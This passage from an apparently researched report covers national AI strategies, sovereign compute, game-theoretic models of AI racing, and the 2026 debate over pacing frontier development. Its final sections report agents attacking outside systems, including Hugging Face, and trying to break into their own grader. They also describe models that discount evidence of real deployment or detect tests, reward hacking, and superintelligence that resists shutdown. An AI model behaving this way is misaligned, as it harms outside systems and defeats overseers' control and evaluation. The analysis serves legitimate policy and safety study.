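Any one of these alone might have an ordinary explanation. Alibaba, for example, could close its models just to make more money. Two or three together would be much harder to explain that way. The case that the companies are racing would weaken if DeepSeek cut its research and fell back on selling API access.

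### Whether China adopts AI faster

China's emphasis on adoption doesn't prove that it is ahead in adoption. CSIS collected three surveys that disagree about who is.

| Survey | What it measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Respondents who use AI for work | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
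| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people who use AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

The surveys can all be roughly right because they count different things. An organisation may count as a user if one department has tried a chatbot, even if most of its staff never use one. In the SAS survey, American organisations were slightly ahead in fully implementing AI.

Overall use of AI at work was practically equal in Greater China and North America, according to McKinsey's survey. Greater China had a larger share of respondents who regularly used AI only for work (25%, compared with 15% in North America), but a smaller share who used it both at work and at home (31%, compared with 42%). The totals in the table combine the two groups.

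Microsoft's figures show that a clearly larger share of people use AI in the United States than in China. But because China's population is so much larger, the figures still imply about 150 million Chinese users and 58 million American ones. Microsoft estimates use from data on its own products, adjusted for differences between countries, so it could miss some people in China, where most use is on Chinese apps.

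Other evidence suggests that which country is ahead depends on the kind of AI. China is ahead in robotaxis and factory robots, but American companies are better prepared for office assistants and agents, which usually run in the cloud. A Chinese state-backed think tank puts cloud use at about 28% in China and 60% in the United States, according to DigiChina. Many Chinese state firms and agencies prefer their own servers, so hundreds of small data centres compete for the same scarce chips.

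Both countries' adoption of AI depends partly on foreign technology. Airbnb's use of Qwen to answer American customers, for example, adds to both AI adoption in the United States and the use of Chinese models.

The surveys also came too early to test AI Plus. Two predate the policy, and Microsoft published the third only three months after it. A fair test would compare how many hours of work similar firms in both countries give to AI and what they produce with it. Beijing's own count in 2027 will be less useful if it includes every new phone.

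## How Europe, the Gulf states and other Asian countries approach AI

Most other governments could not enter a race to AGI even if they wanted to. The combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft is about $2 billion a day in 2026. India's national AI programme has about $1.2 billion for five years, which those four companies spend in about 14 hours.

Racing also looks like poor value. A country that stays out can download an open-weight model a few months later, and if Jeffrey Ding is right about diffusion, it will gain more from using that model widely than it would have from inventing it. So governments look for something they can actually get:

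- **Adoption.** Japan wants to be the easiest country in which to develop and use AI.
- **Control over critical systems.** The European Union worries about hospitals and power grids that run on foreign technology.
- **A place in the supply chain.** South Korea makes the memory that AI chips need.
- **Bargaining power.** The United Arab Emirates (UAE) offers energy and money in return for chips.

### Sovereign AI, layer by layer

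Sovereign AI is a country's effort to control the chips, data centres, data or models its AI depends on. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) proposes measuring it with two fractions: the share of the computing power a country uses that is its own, and the share of the frontier models available to it that are its own. A country with 80% of its computing power at home and only foreign models would score 0.8 on the first and 0 on the second.

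The 0.8 figure could be misleading, because the domestic data centres may be full of American chips. Clancy and Naugle similarly argue that a country that buys its fighter jets abroad always depends on a foreign partner, however many jets it owns.

| Layer | What a country can own | What a foreign supplier or government can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Power and buildings | All of it | Very little, short of an attack |
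| Chips | The ones already installed | Refuse spare parts and newer chips |
| Cloud software | All of it, if the software is open-source | Stop updates or suspend accounts |
| Closed model | Nothing except a contract | End access the same day |
| Open-weight model | A permanent copy | Withhold the next version |

Europeans have already had some experience of this. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email after the United States put sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself.

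### The European Union

In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a "tech sovereignty package", which includes draft laws on chips and on cloud computing and AI. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that Europe "cannot afford to depend on others" for technology that keeps hospitals and power grids running, according to the Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026). A year earlier she had said that AI would approach human reasoning by 2026, but the package is mainly meant to reduce that dependence, not to build AGI.

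The European spending figures are mostly targets for what governments and private investors might spend, according to Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026). They include €120 billion for chips, €200 billion for data centres, and €100 billion for cloud services, AI and "gigafactories".

The most concrete part of the EU's plans is seven very large AI data centres, called gigafactories. The EU and national governments would buy €10 billion of computing time in advance, which they hope will attract another €20 billion from private investors (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). The EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion so far, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Member states are supposed to match that amount, and the rest depends on the EU's next long-term budget.

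Open Future puts the minimum size at 75,000 chips at each of four sites and 100,000 at each of the other three, or 600,000 in total. E&E News' *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* gives ranges with minimums that total only 220,000, perhaps because the sites will grow in two phases. At $40,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost $24 billion and leave about $10 billion for buildings and power, so the budget is roughly enough if all the money arrives. But the four American companies spend the equivalent of €30 billion every 17 days.

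Bids for the AI gigafactories were due on 12 November, but EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for one group of projects to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budgets. The winning sites should start operating within 18 months of selection, which means late 2028 for most of them.

Europe's planned AI gigafactories will probably run on American chips. *AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure*, a presentation by a European Commission official (Ceccarelli, 2026), puts Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers of AI chips and systems at about 100% and lists export controls among the risks. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the gigafactories, according to *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing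 capacity*.

The draft cloud law takes a more gradual approach to dependence, setting four levels of sovereignty for companies that store public-sector data. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* summarises the requirements, and Blancato's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026) assesses whether the big American cloud companies could meet them.

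| Level | Main requirement | Could American companies qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure in the EU | Yes |
| 2 | Proof of independence from non-EU countries | Possibly, through ventures with European majority owners |
| 3 | European ownership, control and staff | Only if the Commission makes an exception |
| 4 | Full control of the supply chain | No |

Level 4 would cover only about 1% of public-sector data, such as defence records. If "supply chain" includes chips, not even a European company could meet that level for AI today. Blancato says the Commission left out a "Buy European" rule to avoid American retaliation. National governments would enforce the levels, so American companies could look for contracts in more lenient countries.

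### Europe's compute, talent and adoption

Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 300 sources for *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* and concluded that Europe is not ready for AGI, which they think could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040 or sooner.

The EU had nearly 5% of the world's AI computing performance, though the data cover only 10–20% of AI supercomputers. Industrial electricity there cost 158% more than in the United States in 2023. Approval for a new data centre takes an average of 48 months, which the draft cloud law would cut to 12 months in special zones.

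Europe trains good AI researchers but loses many of them. In 2022 about 8% of the world's top AI researchers worked in continental Europe and another 8% in the UK, while most worked for American organisations. The EU has more than enough people who can use basic AI methods, but fewer than 63 qualified candidates for every 100 vacancies in advanced AI engineering.

In 2024, 13.5% of EU firms used AI. The share ranged from 4% in Romania to 24% in Denmark, and from 11% among small firms to 41% among large ones. In a McKinsey survey, 80% of European respondents and 82% of North American ones said their organisations used AI in at least one part of the business.

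These figures are old, but adoption is clearly where Europe is closest to the United States. Europe is in a reasonable position if power comes from widespread use of AI, but a very bad one if it comes from reaching AGI first.

Europe's best source of leverage is ASML, the only company that builds the machines needed to make the most advanced chips. In theory, the Netherlands could delay deliveries or repairs if Washington cut Europe off from American models. But ASML depends on American technology, and Europe depends on the United States for defence, cloud services and energy. Negele and colleagues compare this situation to mutual deterrence. ASML is therefore more useful for discouraging a cut-off than for winning concessions.

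A cut-off is conceivable. The Biden administration's short-lived AI Diffusion Rule would have put limits on chip sales to 18 EU countries, several of them NATO allies.

### Mistral

Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, is the EU's leading developer of large models. Negele and colleagues put its best model 6–12 months behind the leading American and Chinese ones in 2025. Sacra's *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI* estimates that Mistral's annualised revenue reached $400 million in January 2026, up from about $20 million a year earlier. Anthropic's annualised revenue in February 2026 was 35 times Mistral's January figure.

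In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, nearly twice its valuation a year earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*. OpenAI spends €3 billion in about two weeks. Samsung led the investment in Mistral, a fund set up by the European Commission was one of two co-leaders, and Nvidia also took part.

Mistral competes on the control it gives customers as well as on the ability of its models. Customers can run its open-weight models on their own servers or in Mistral's data centres. The company plans to have up to one gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030 and wants large customers to commit to buying some of it for several years.

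In August, Mistral AI announced in *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) that it would also host models from other developers, starting with GLM-5.2 from China's Zhipu. A European bank could therefore run a Chinese model on American chips in a French company's data centre. This makes sense if the bank mainly wants to keep its data in Europe, but Mistral's decision to host other developers' models suggests that its own don't meet every customer's needs.

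### The United Kingdom

The British government wants to support promising companies and to understand frontier AI better than other governments. Its *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) says that leading in AI requires strength in hardware, but the government expects to rely on "trusted partners" for some of that hardware.

Britain's public funding for sovereign AI is modest. Its Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million, and in June 2026 the government announced £1.1 billion for the chip industry, according to Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026). The unit first bought shares in Callosum, an AI infrastructure start-up, and gave six other companies time on public supercomputers. In November it invested in Fractile, which designs AI chips.

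In the UK, demand for public computing power far exceeds supply. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that start-ups asked for more than 67 million chip-hours in three months. That would keep about 7,600 chips busy for a year, while Isambard-AI, the country's best-known public AI supercomputer, has about 5,400 chips.

Britain's advantage is expertise. The AI Security Institute tests leading American models, and Negele and colleagues estimate that at least 300 people at the institute and its parent department study AI or make policy for it. The EU's AI Office started with less than half the institute's budget, although it has much stronger legal powers. But Britain depends on American companies for the models it tests and for much of its new infrastructure. A 2025 agreement with the United States involved £31 billion of investment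 in British data centres and other AI infrastructure.

### The Gulf states

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have plenty of energy and money but few chips or researchers. Both want to earn money from computing power as they have from oil, and to stay important to Washington when oil matters less.

The UAE officially aims to be a world leader in AI by 2031. G42, an Abu Dhabi company with close ties to the ruling family, builds data centres, and a state-backed fund, MGX, has invested in OpenAI and xAI. A government research institute develops the Falcon family of open models.

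In May 2025 the UAE and the United States agreed to build a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Negele and colleagues report that the UAE could import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, almost as many as the EU plans for all seven of its gigafactories. In return the UAE would invest in American data centres of similar scale and align its security standards with American ones. The first approvals were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

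Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up Humain in May 2025 to sell data centres, cloud services and models. Humain plans about 1.9 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, with chips from Nvidia and AMD. It also offers ALLaM, an Arabic model. Researchers built most of the early versions by giving Meta's Llama 2 further training in Arabic.

### What Washington could cut off in Abu Dhabi

The first big project on the UAE campus is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre. Under the plan OpenAI announced in 2025, G42 would build it, OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, and Nvidia would supply the chips. If the two governments fell out, the UAE could lose access in stages:

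1. **The same day:** OpenAI could switch off its models, whose weights it controls, and Oracle could suspend its cloud software.
2. **Over the following months:** Nvidia would have to stop sending spare parts, so broken machines would stay broken.
3. **Over the following years:** The Commerce Department would refuse licences for newer chips, and the data centre would become obsolete.

The UAE would keep the buildings, the power supply and any chips that G42 owned. Unless those chips had a remote lock, engineers could probably get many of them running again with Falcon or a Chinese open model. That would be enough for government offices and hospitals, but not for selling frontier AI to the world.

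The UAE could retaliate by cutting the power or withdrawing its investments. OpenAI would lose a large data centre, but it has others, while the UAE has no other supplier of equally good chips.

Owning data centres also exposes the Gulf states to attack, because they are well within range of Iran's drones. Clancy and Naugle cite Iran's use of drones against data centres as an example of how a country can weaken a rival's AI.

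### India, Japan and South Korea

**India** mainly wants AI that works in its many languages and in public services. The government's IndiaAI Mission rents about 38,000 chips to start-ups and researchers for less than a dollar an hour each. It also supports companies such as Sarvam, which released a model with 105 billion parameters in February 2026. In late 2025 Google and Microsoft pledged to invest a total of $32.5 billion in India, about 27 times the mission's budget.

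**Japan** passed a law in 2025 to promote AI, with few obligations for companies. Adoption is low. A government survey published that year found that only about 27% of people had used generative AI. Japan has promised at least 10 trillion yen (about $65 billion) of public support for AI and chips by 2030. Much of it is for manufacturing, including support for Rapidus, which hopes to mass-produce advanced chips from 2027. Japanese firms supply essential chipmaking machines and chemicals, but Japan buys AI chips from Nvidia and models from OpenAI, which sells them through a joint venture with SoftBank.

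**South Korea** aims to become one of the world's top three AI powers, the boldest goal of the three countries. Its 2026 budget includes about 10 trillion won ($7 billion) for AI, and Nvidia has agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to the government and four Korean groups. Nvidia also depends on South Korea, because SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory in the world's AI chips.

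The government also runs a contest to build a national model at least 95% as capable as the world's best. It chose five teams in August 2025. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, the country's biggest internet company, because part of Naver's model used weights from Alibaba's Qwen.

### Build a national model or adapt an open one

Like Naver, many AI developers build on another developer's model to reduce costs. The UAE's K2 Think started from Qwen, and Sarvam built an earlier model on one of Mistral's.

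Negele and colleagues cite a projection that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027, with costs growing 2.4-fold a year. A country that wanted a new frontier model every year from 2027 to 2029 would pay about $9 billion for the training runs alone.

Suppose a country instead takes an open model that uses 40 billion parameters per token and trains it further on 100 billion tokens of local law, news and literature. Training takes about 240 billion operations per token. H200 chips running at 40% of their top speed would need about 17,000 chip-hours, or roughly $50,000 at $3 an hour. Collecting good text, testing the model and repeating failed runs might raise the total to $1 million, still a thousandth of the cost of the frontier run.

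The adapted model would probably also be better than most national models, since even Mistral's models have lagged further behind the frontier than the best Chinese open models have.

Adapting an existing model has risks that the price doesn't reflect. The original developer chose the training data, and Chinese models tend to avoid or slant subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive. Nobody can reliably rule out a hidden flaw in the weights. Moonshot or Alibaba could also stop releasing its best models, and a country that had only adapted them would have few people who knew how to train one from scratch.

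That last risk is the best reason for a country to build its own models. It justifies keeping a team that trains medium-sized models, as India does, but not spending billions to match OpenAI. A national model trained on Nvidia chips would still depend on the US government.

People who expect the first AGI to bring lasting power may find this complacent, but on their view a national model that is six months behind would also offer little protection. These countries would do better to bargain for access to the leaders' models or to pool their money. France and Germany took a step towards pooling in November 2025 with a "Frontier AI Initiative", but gave few details at the time. Negele and colleagues want the EU to commission a report on AGI within six months, before it commits hundreds of billions of euros, because the technology could change and make the spending useless.

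The amounts in the table are not directly comparable, because some are budgets and others are plans or private spending.

| | Main aim | Money or compute | Made at home | Bought abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Reach AGI first, or spread American technology | $720–740 billion of capital expenditure by four companies in 2026 | Leading closed models, chip designs, cloud services | Taiwanese chipmaking, Dutch machines, Korean memory |
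| China | Widespread use and self-reliance | No single total; provinces and companies pay for much of it | Leading open models, robots, Huawei chips | Some Nvidia chips, older Dutch machines |
| European Union | Less dependence | €30 billion planned for gigafactories | ASML's machines, Mistral's models | Nearly all AI chips, most cloud services |
| United Kingdom | Expertise and new companies | £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit, £1.1 billion for chips | AI testing, chip design | Leading models, most AI chips |
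| UAE | Income and influence from computing power | Five-gigawatt campus planned | Energy, data centres, Falcon models | Nvidia chips, OpenAI's models |
| Saudi Arabia | An economy less dependent on oil | 1.9 gigawatts planned by 2030 | Energy, data centres, ALLaM | Nvidia and AMD chips |
| India | Public services and local languages | $1.2 billion over five years, 38,000 chips | Sarvam's and other local models | AI chips, American cloud services |
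| Japan | Easy development and use of AI | $65 billion for AI and chips by 2030 | Chipmaking machines and chemicals | Nvidia chips, OpenAI's models |
| South Korea | A place in the top three | $7 billion in 2026, 260,000 chips promised | Memory chips, national models | Nvidia chips |

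## What racing does to safety

Countries that stay out of the race could still suffer badly if the winner lost control of its AI. "Loss of control" means that people can no longer constrain what an AI does, even when it acts in ways nobody intended. Companies and governments can reduce the risk by working more slowly, but a race gives each of them a reason not to.

### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this problem into a small mathematical model. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed:

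- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e* is enmity. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

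The parameter μ measures how much teams differ in ability. Skipping precautions can decide the race when μ is small, but it rarely changes who wins when μ is large.

In one case, two teams have *e* = 1 and μ = 1, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. A laboratory could be in this position even if it knows exactly what staff and chips it has, because it may not know how hard AGI is to build.

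Both teams start with a safety level of 0.8, and each wins half the time. If one team cuts its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. A win is worth 0.8, so the team gains 0.008. It also loses 0.005, because the wins it would have had anyway are now slightly more dangerous. The gain is larger than the loss, so the other team makes the same cut. Both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where another cut would gain 0.005 and lose 0.005. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice, and the chance of disaster there is 50%.

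Each team now has an expected payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had chosen total safety. They can't stay at total safety without an agreement, because a team that cut its safety from 1 to 0.99 would gain 0.01 and lose only 0.005.

### Rivals, enmity and information

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. Here *n* is the number of teams, *e* is the enmity between them, and μ is the importance of skill. More teams and more enmity therefore raise the risk, and a greater role for skill lowers it. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's.

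| Teams, enmity and role of skill | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, μ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

The surprising result is that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know how strong they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut its own safety precautions to stay in front.

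If both teams have full information, the leader's safety level is its lead in capability divided by *e*, the enmity between the teams. Suppose the two capabilities are 0.8 and 0.5 and enmity is 1. The leader can then go no higher than a safety level of 0.3, because at 0.4 a rival that took no precautions would beat it by 0.5 to 0.4. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6. The rival would then have to set its own level below 0.3 to win, and it would rather accept a 60% chance that the leader succeeds, which it values half as much as its own success.

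Frontier AI probably resembles this case most. Companies publish their scores, and the leading models are often only weeks apart.

Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

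Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. OpenAI similarly promises in its charter to stop competing with a careful project that gets close to AGI first. Keeping capabilities secret can also improve safety in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report kept details of its progress from rivals, so they may have had mixed effects on safety.

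The percentages depend on made-up inputs, so the model is useful for judging the direction of each effect but not the size of the risk. It also assumes that safety work always slows development, but customers will pay more for an agent that does what they ask, so companies have a commercial reason to do some of that work. They have much less reason to study dangers that would appear only in systems far more capable than anything they sell.

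### When holding back pays

Governments face a similar choice. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), written for RAND, models the United States and China in a series of games. The simplest is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither competed. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other.

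Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of a pre-emptive strike and "wonder weapons" that come from AGI breakthroughs. Each addition makes the competition worse, even repeated play, which often helps players cooperate by letting them punish a cheat later. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems.

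An earlier study, RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, deals with the same choice. According to RAND, cooperation depends on both governments deciding that the risks of going faster outweigh the advantage of being first.

Suppose, for illustration, that mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, winning the race alone is worth 15 and a disaster is worth 0. If its rival holds back, a country does better on average by racing unless the chance of disaster is above about 33%. If winning is worth only 12, the threshold falls to about 17%. A risk of 10% a year adds up to 34% over four years, so a country that would race for one year might not be willing to race for four.

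*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the dangers are already large enough to make the race a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would prefer to race whatever it expected the other to do. In the paper's example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will.

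The disagreement is about the winner's payoff of 2. Someone who expects the winner to enjoy decades of safe dominance would set it above 10, which turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a government knowingly accepts a terrible risk. The United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. It also believes there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about national survival will build it. An agreement could change that decision, but only with checks good enough to bring the 20% below 10%.

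*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

### The case against racing

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman grant the racers' assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. They then identify three dangers that a country would have to survive one after another.

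If an American superintelligence could disarm China, China has a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The American lead disappears if China can steal the technology, but security good enough to prevent theft makes an attack more attractive.

An AI system that could defeat every army would be exceptionally dangerous if its developers lost control of it. It would also have to improve very quickly to become decisive before rivals caught up, which would leave researchers little time to find out whether the methods that controlled earlier versions still worked.

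**Concentration of power.** The few people who controlled an AGI system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. A race meant to protect democracy from China could end in a coup at home, especially if the winner built its system in secret.

If a country had an 80% chance of getting past each of the three dangers, it would have only a 51% chance of getting past them all. Nobody knows the true figures, but a country would need very good odds on each danger to have a good chance of getting past all three.

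This argument works only against people who accept its assumptions. It has little force against David Sacks, who wants the world to buy American technology, a goal that doesn't require a decisive military advantage. If James Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, both the danger of war and the reason to race are smaller.

Rendall and colleagues put more weight on loss of control than on being overtaken or starting a war, because those two dangers are familiar from earlier arms races. In reinforcement learning, capable models often find unintended ways to earn rewards. Many different goals can also produce the same good behaviour during training, so a model might act quite differently outside it. Tests help less than they used to, because frontier models can often detect when someone is testing them. A superintelligence could achieve almost any goal more easily if it had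 more resources and wasn't switched off, so it might resist people even if it had no hostility towards them.

People still disagree about how likely this is. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% gave at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though it would not necessarily be superintelligent.

A race leaves less time for safety research and draws money and staff away from it. It also encourages secrecy, so laboratories learn less from one another's mistakes. The least cautious developer may then decide the outcome for everyone. If ten laboratories each had an independent 5% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one did.

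Leopold Aschenbrenner used the same danger as an argument for racing. He wrote that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it to get safety right and then negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes China will not attack first, that Washington can frighten or defeat Beijing without unacceptable losses, and that the American government will care enough about safety to give up some of its lead for it. Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports Aschenbrenner, because a lead does increase safety in it, but a team has to take risks to get that lead.

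### Why a careful developer might keep going

Anthropic has long justified building dangerous technology by arguing that less careful developers would build it anyway. Quartz (2026) reports that the company argued in June against pausing alone, because that would change who leads without giving the world a real chance to deliberate. It wanted laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check the others, but admitted that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos".

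Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about checking because they think a superintelligence project would stand out from civilian AI through its energy use, supply chains and staff. That may be true of a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but the distinction has been less clear in practice, since OpenAI and Anthropic use the coding agents they sell to build their next models.

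In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress, going further than Anthropic had in June. Amodei's reasons were that AI had started to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked outside systems. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous agent behaves. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

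His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

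Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party (Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). In his view, if they slowed down more, those projects would take the same safety risks and might give China military dominance.

This is close to the rule in the model, where the leader's safety depends on its lead. The United States leads China's best public models by about three months in general ability and perhaps seven in cybersecurity. By Amodei's rule, democracies could therefore gain only part of the year or two he wants unless China slowed down too.

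Armstrong and colleagues don't test the claim that stopping alone makes things worse, but the definitions in their model are enough to do so. The test case is the two teams from the first example, with one of them raising its safety from 0.5 to 1.

| What the rival does | Risk of disaster before | Risk of disaster after |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its safety at 0.5 | 50% | 44% |
| Chooses whatever is best for itself | 50% | 12% |
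| Keeps its safety at 0.2 whatever happens | 73% | 78% |

In the middle row, the rival raises its own safety to about 0.82 because it no longer has to take risks to keep up. The careful team wins only a third of the time, but the world is much safer. In the last row, the rival is reckless by nature, and the careful team helps the world more by staying competitive. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on what its rivals are like. If they cut corners mainly because they fear losing, a credible promise to slow down could make them safer.

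### What the critics say

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never explains what a Chinese "lead" would consist of. Like Fearon, he points out that drones need factories as well as a good model. He also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay, which warns that AI may escape human control but assumes that Chinese AI would obey the Chinese government. An overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it had to act soon or lose the chance.

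Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should set its own pace at all. Sam Altman and Elon Musk welcomed Amodei's essay, which he wrote while Anthropic was winning the commercial race. An agreement to slow down together could also protect whichever company is ahead. That is a good reason for governments to set the terms, though it doesn't make the safety argument wrong.

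In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) again rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argued that Anthropic improves the whole industry through a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He argued that a company has more of this influence when it leads, but admitted that being ahead also speeds up the field. He believes that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

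Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require a deal with China. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he proposes that American companies pause research first, to gain time and show China that they are serious. The US government would then try very hard to negotiate a deal. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, the companies would resume research, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

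China could drag out the talks until the American lead was gone. There are two reasons to think the lead would last longer than three months. Chinese developers have less computing power, and several of them keep up by learning from American models, so they would have less to copy if the Americans stopped. But DeepSeek wants its next model to help build the one after it, and a developer that managed this would depend less on other developers.

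Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, doubts that China would agree to any deal that kept it permanently in second place, as a treaty freezing today's positions would. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. The threat might work, but it could also increase the hostility that makes the race dangerous.

### Incidents and pauses in 2026

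In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several companies entered outside computer systems during tests. In the case that worried Amodei most, a group of OpenAI agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Amodei writes that the agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded them. They did little damage. He fears that within 6–12 months, more capable agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

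Anthropic disclosed four cases of its own between late July and early September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems were real. Meta and Google confirmed similar cases.

These incidents are good evidence that companies cannot yet reliably control or contain their own agents. They are weaker evidence that racing is to blame, because a company with no rivals could also set up a test badly. To show that competition was the cause, investigators would need to find precautions that a company skipped to meet a deadline.

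OpenAI slowed down twice. Axios reported that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

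Anthropic followed on 30 November, delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It is continuing smaller research and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time such measures buy. Lifland gives these median results:

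| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Put off one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for research | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait 60–90 days, as Amodei wants the law to require | About 2 months for AI research, 3.5–5 months for white-collar work |

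Delaying the run by six weeks can set progress back by only a few days because Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime. When the run starts, it will use better methods and produce a more capable model than it would have in November. Waiting periods delay progress more because they slow down the research itself. The estimates for them assume that developers keep waiting as AI improves, and the 60–90 day row also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland thinks the 2–3 day estimate is slightly too low, and all of these figures are very uncertain.

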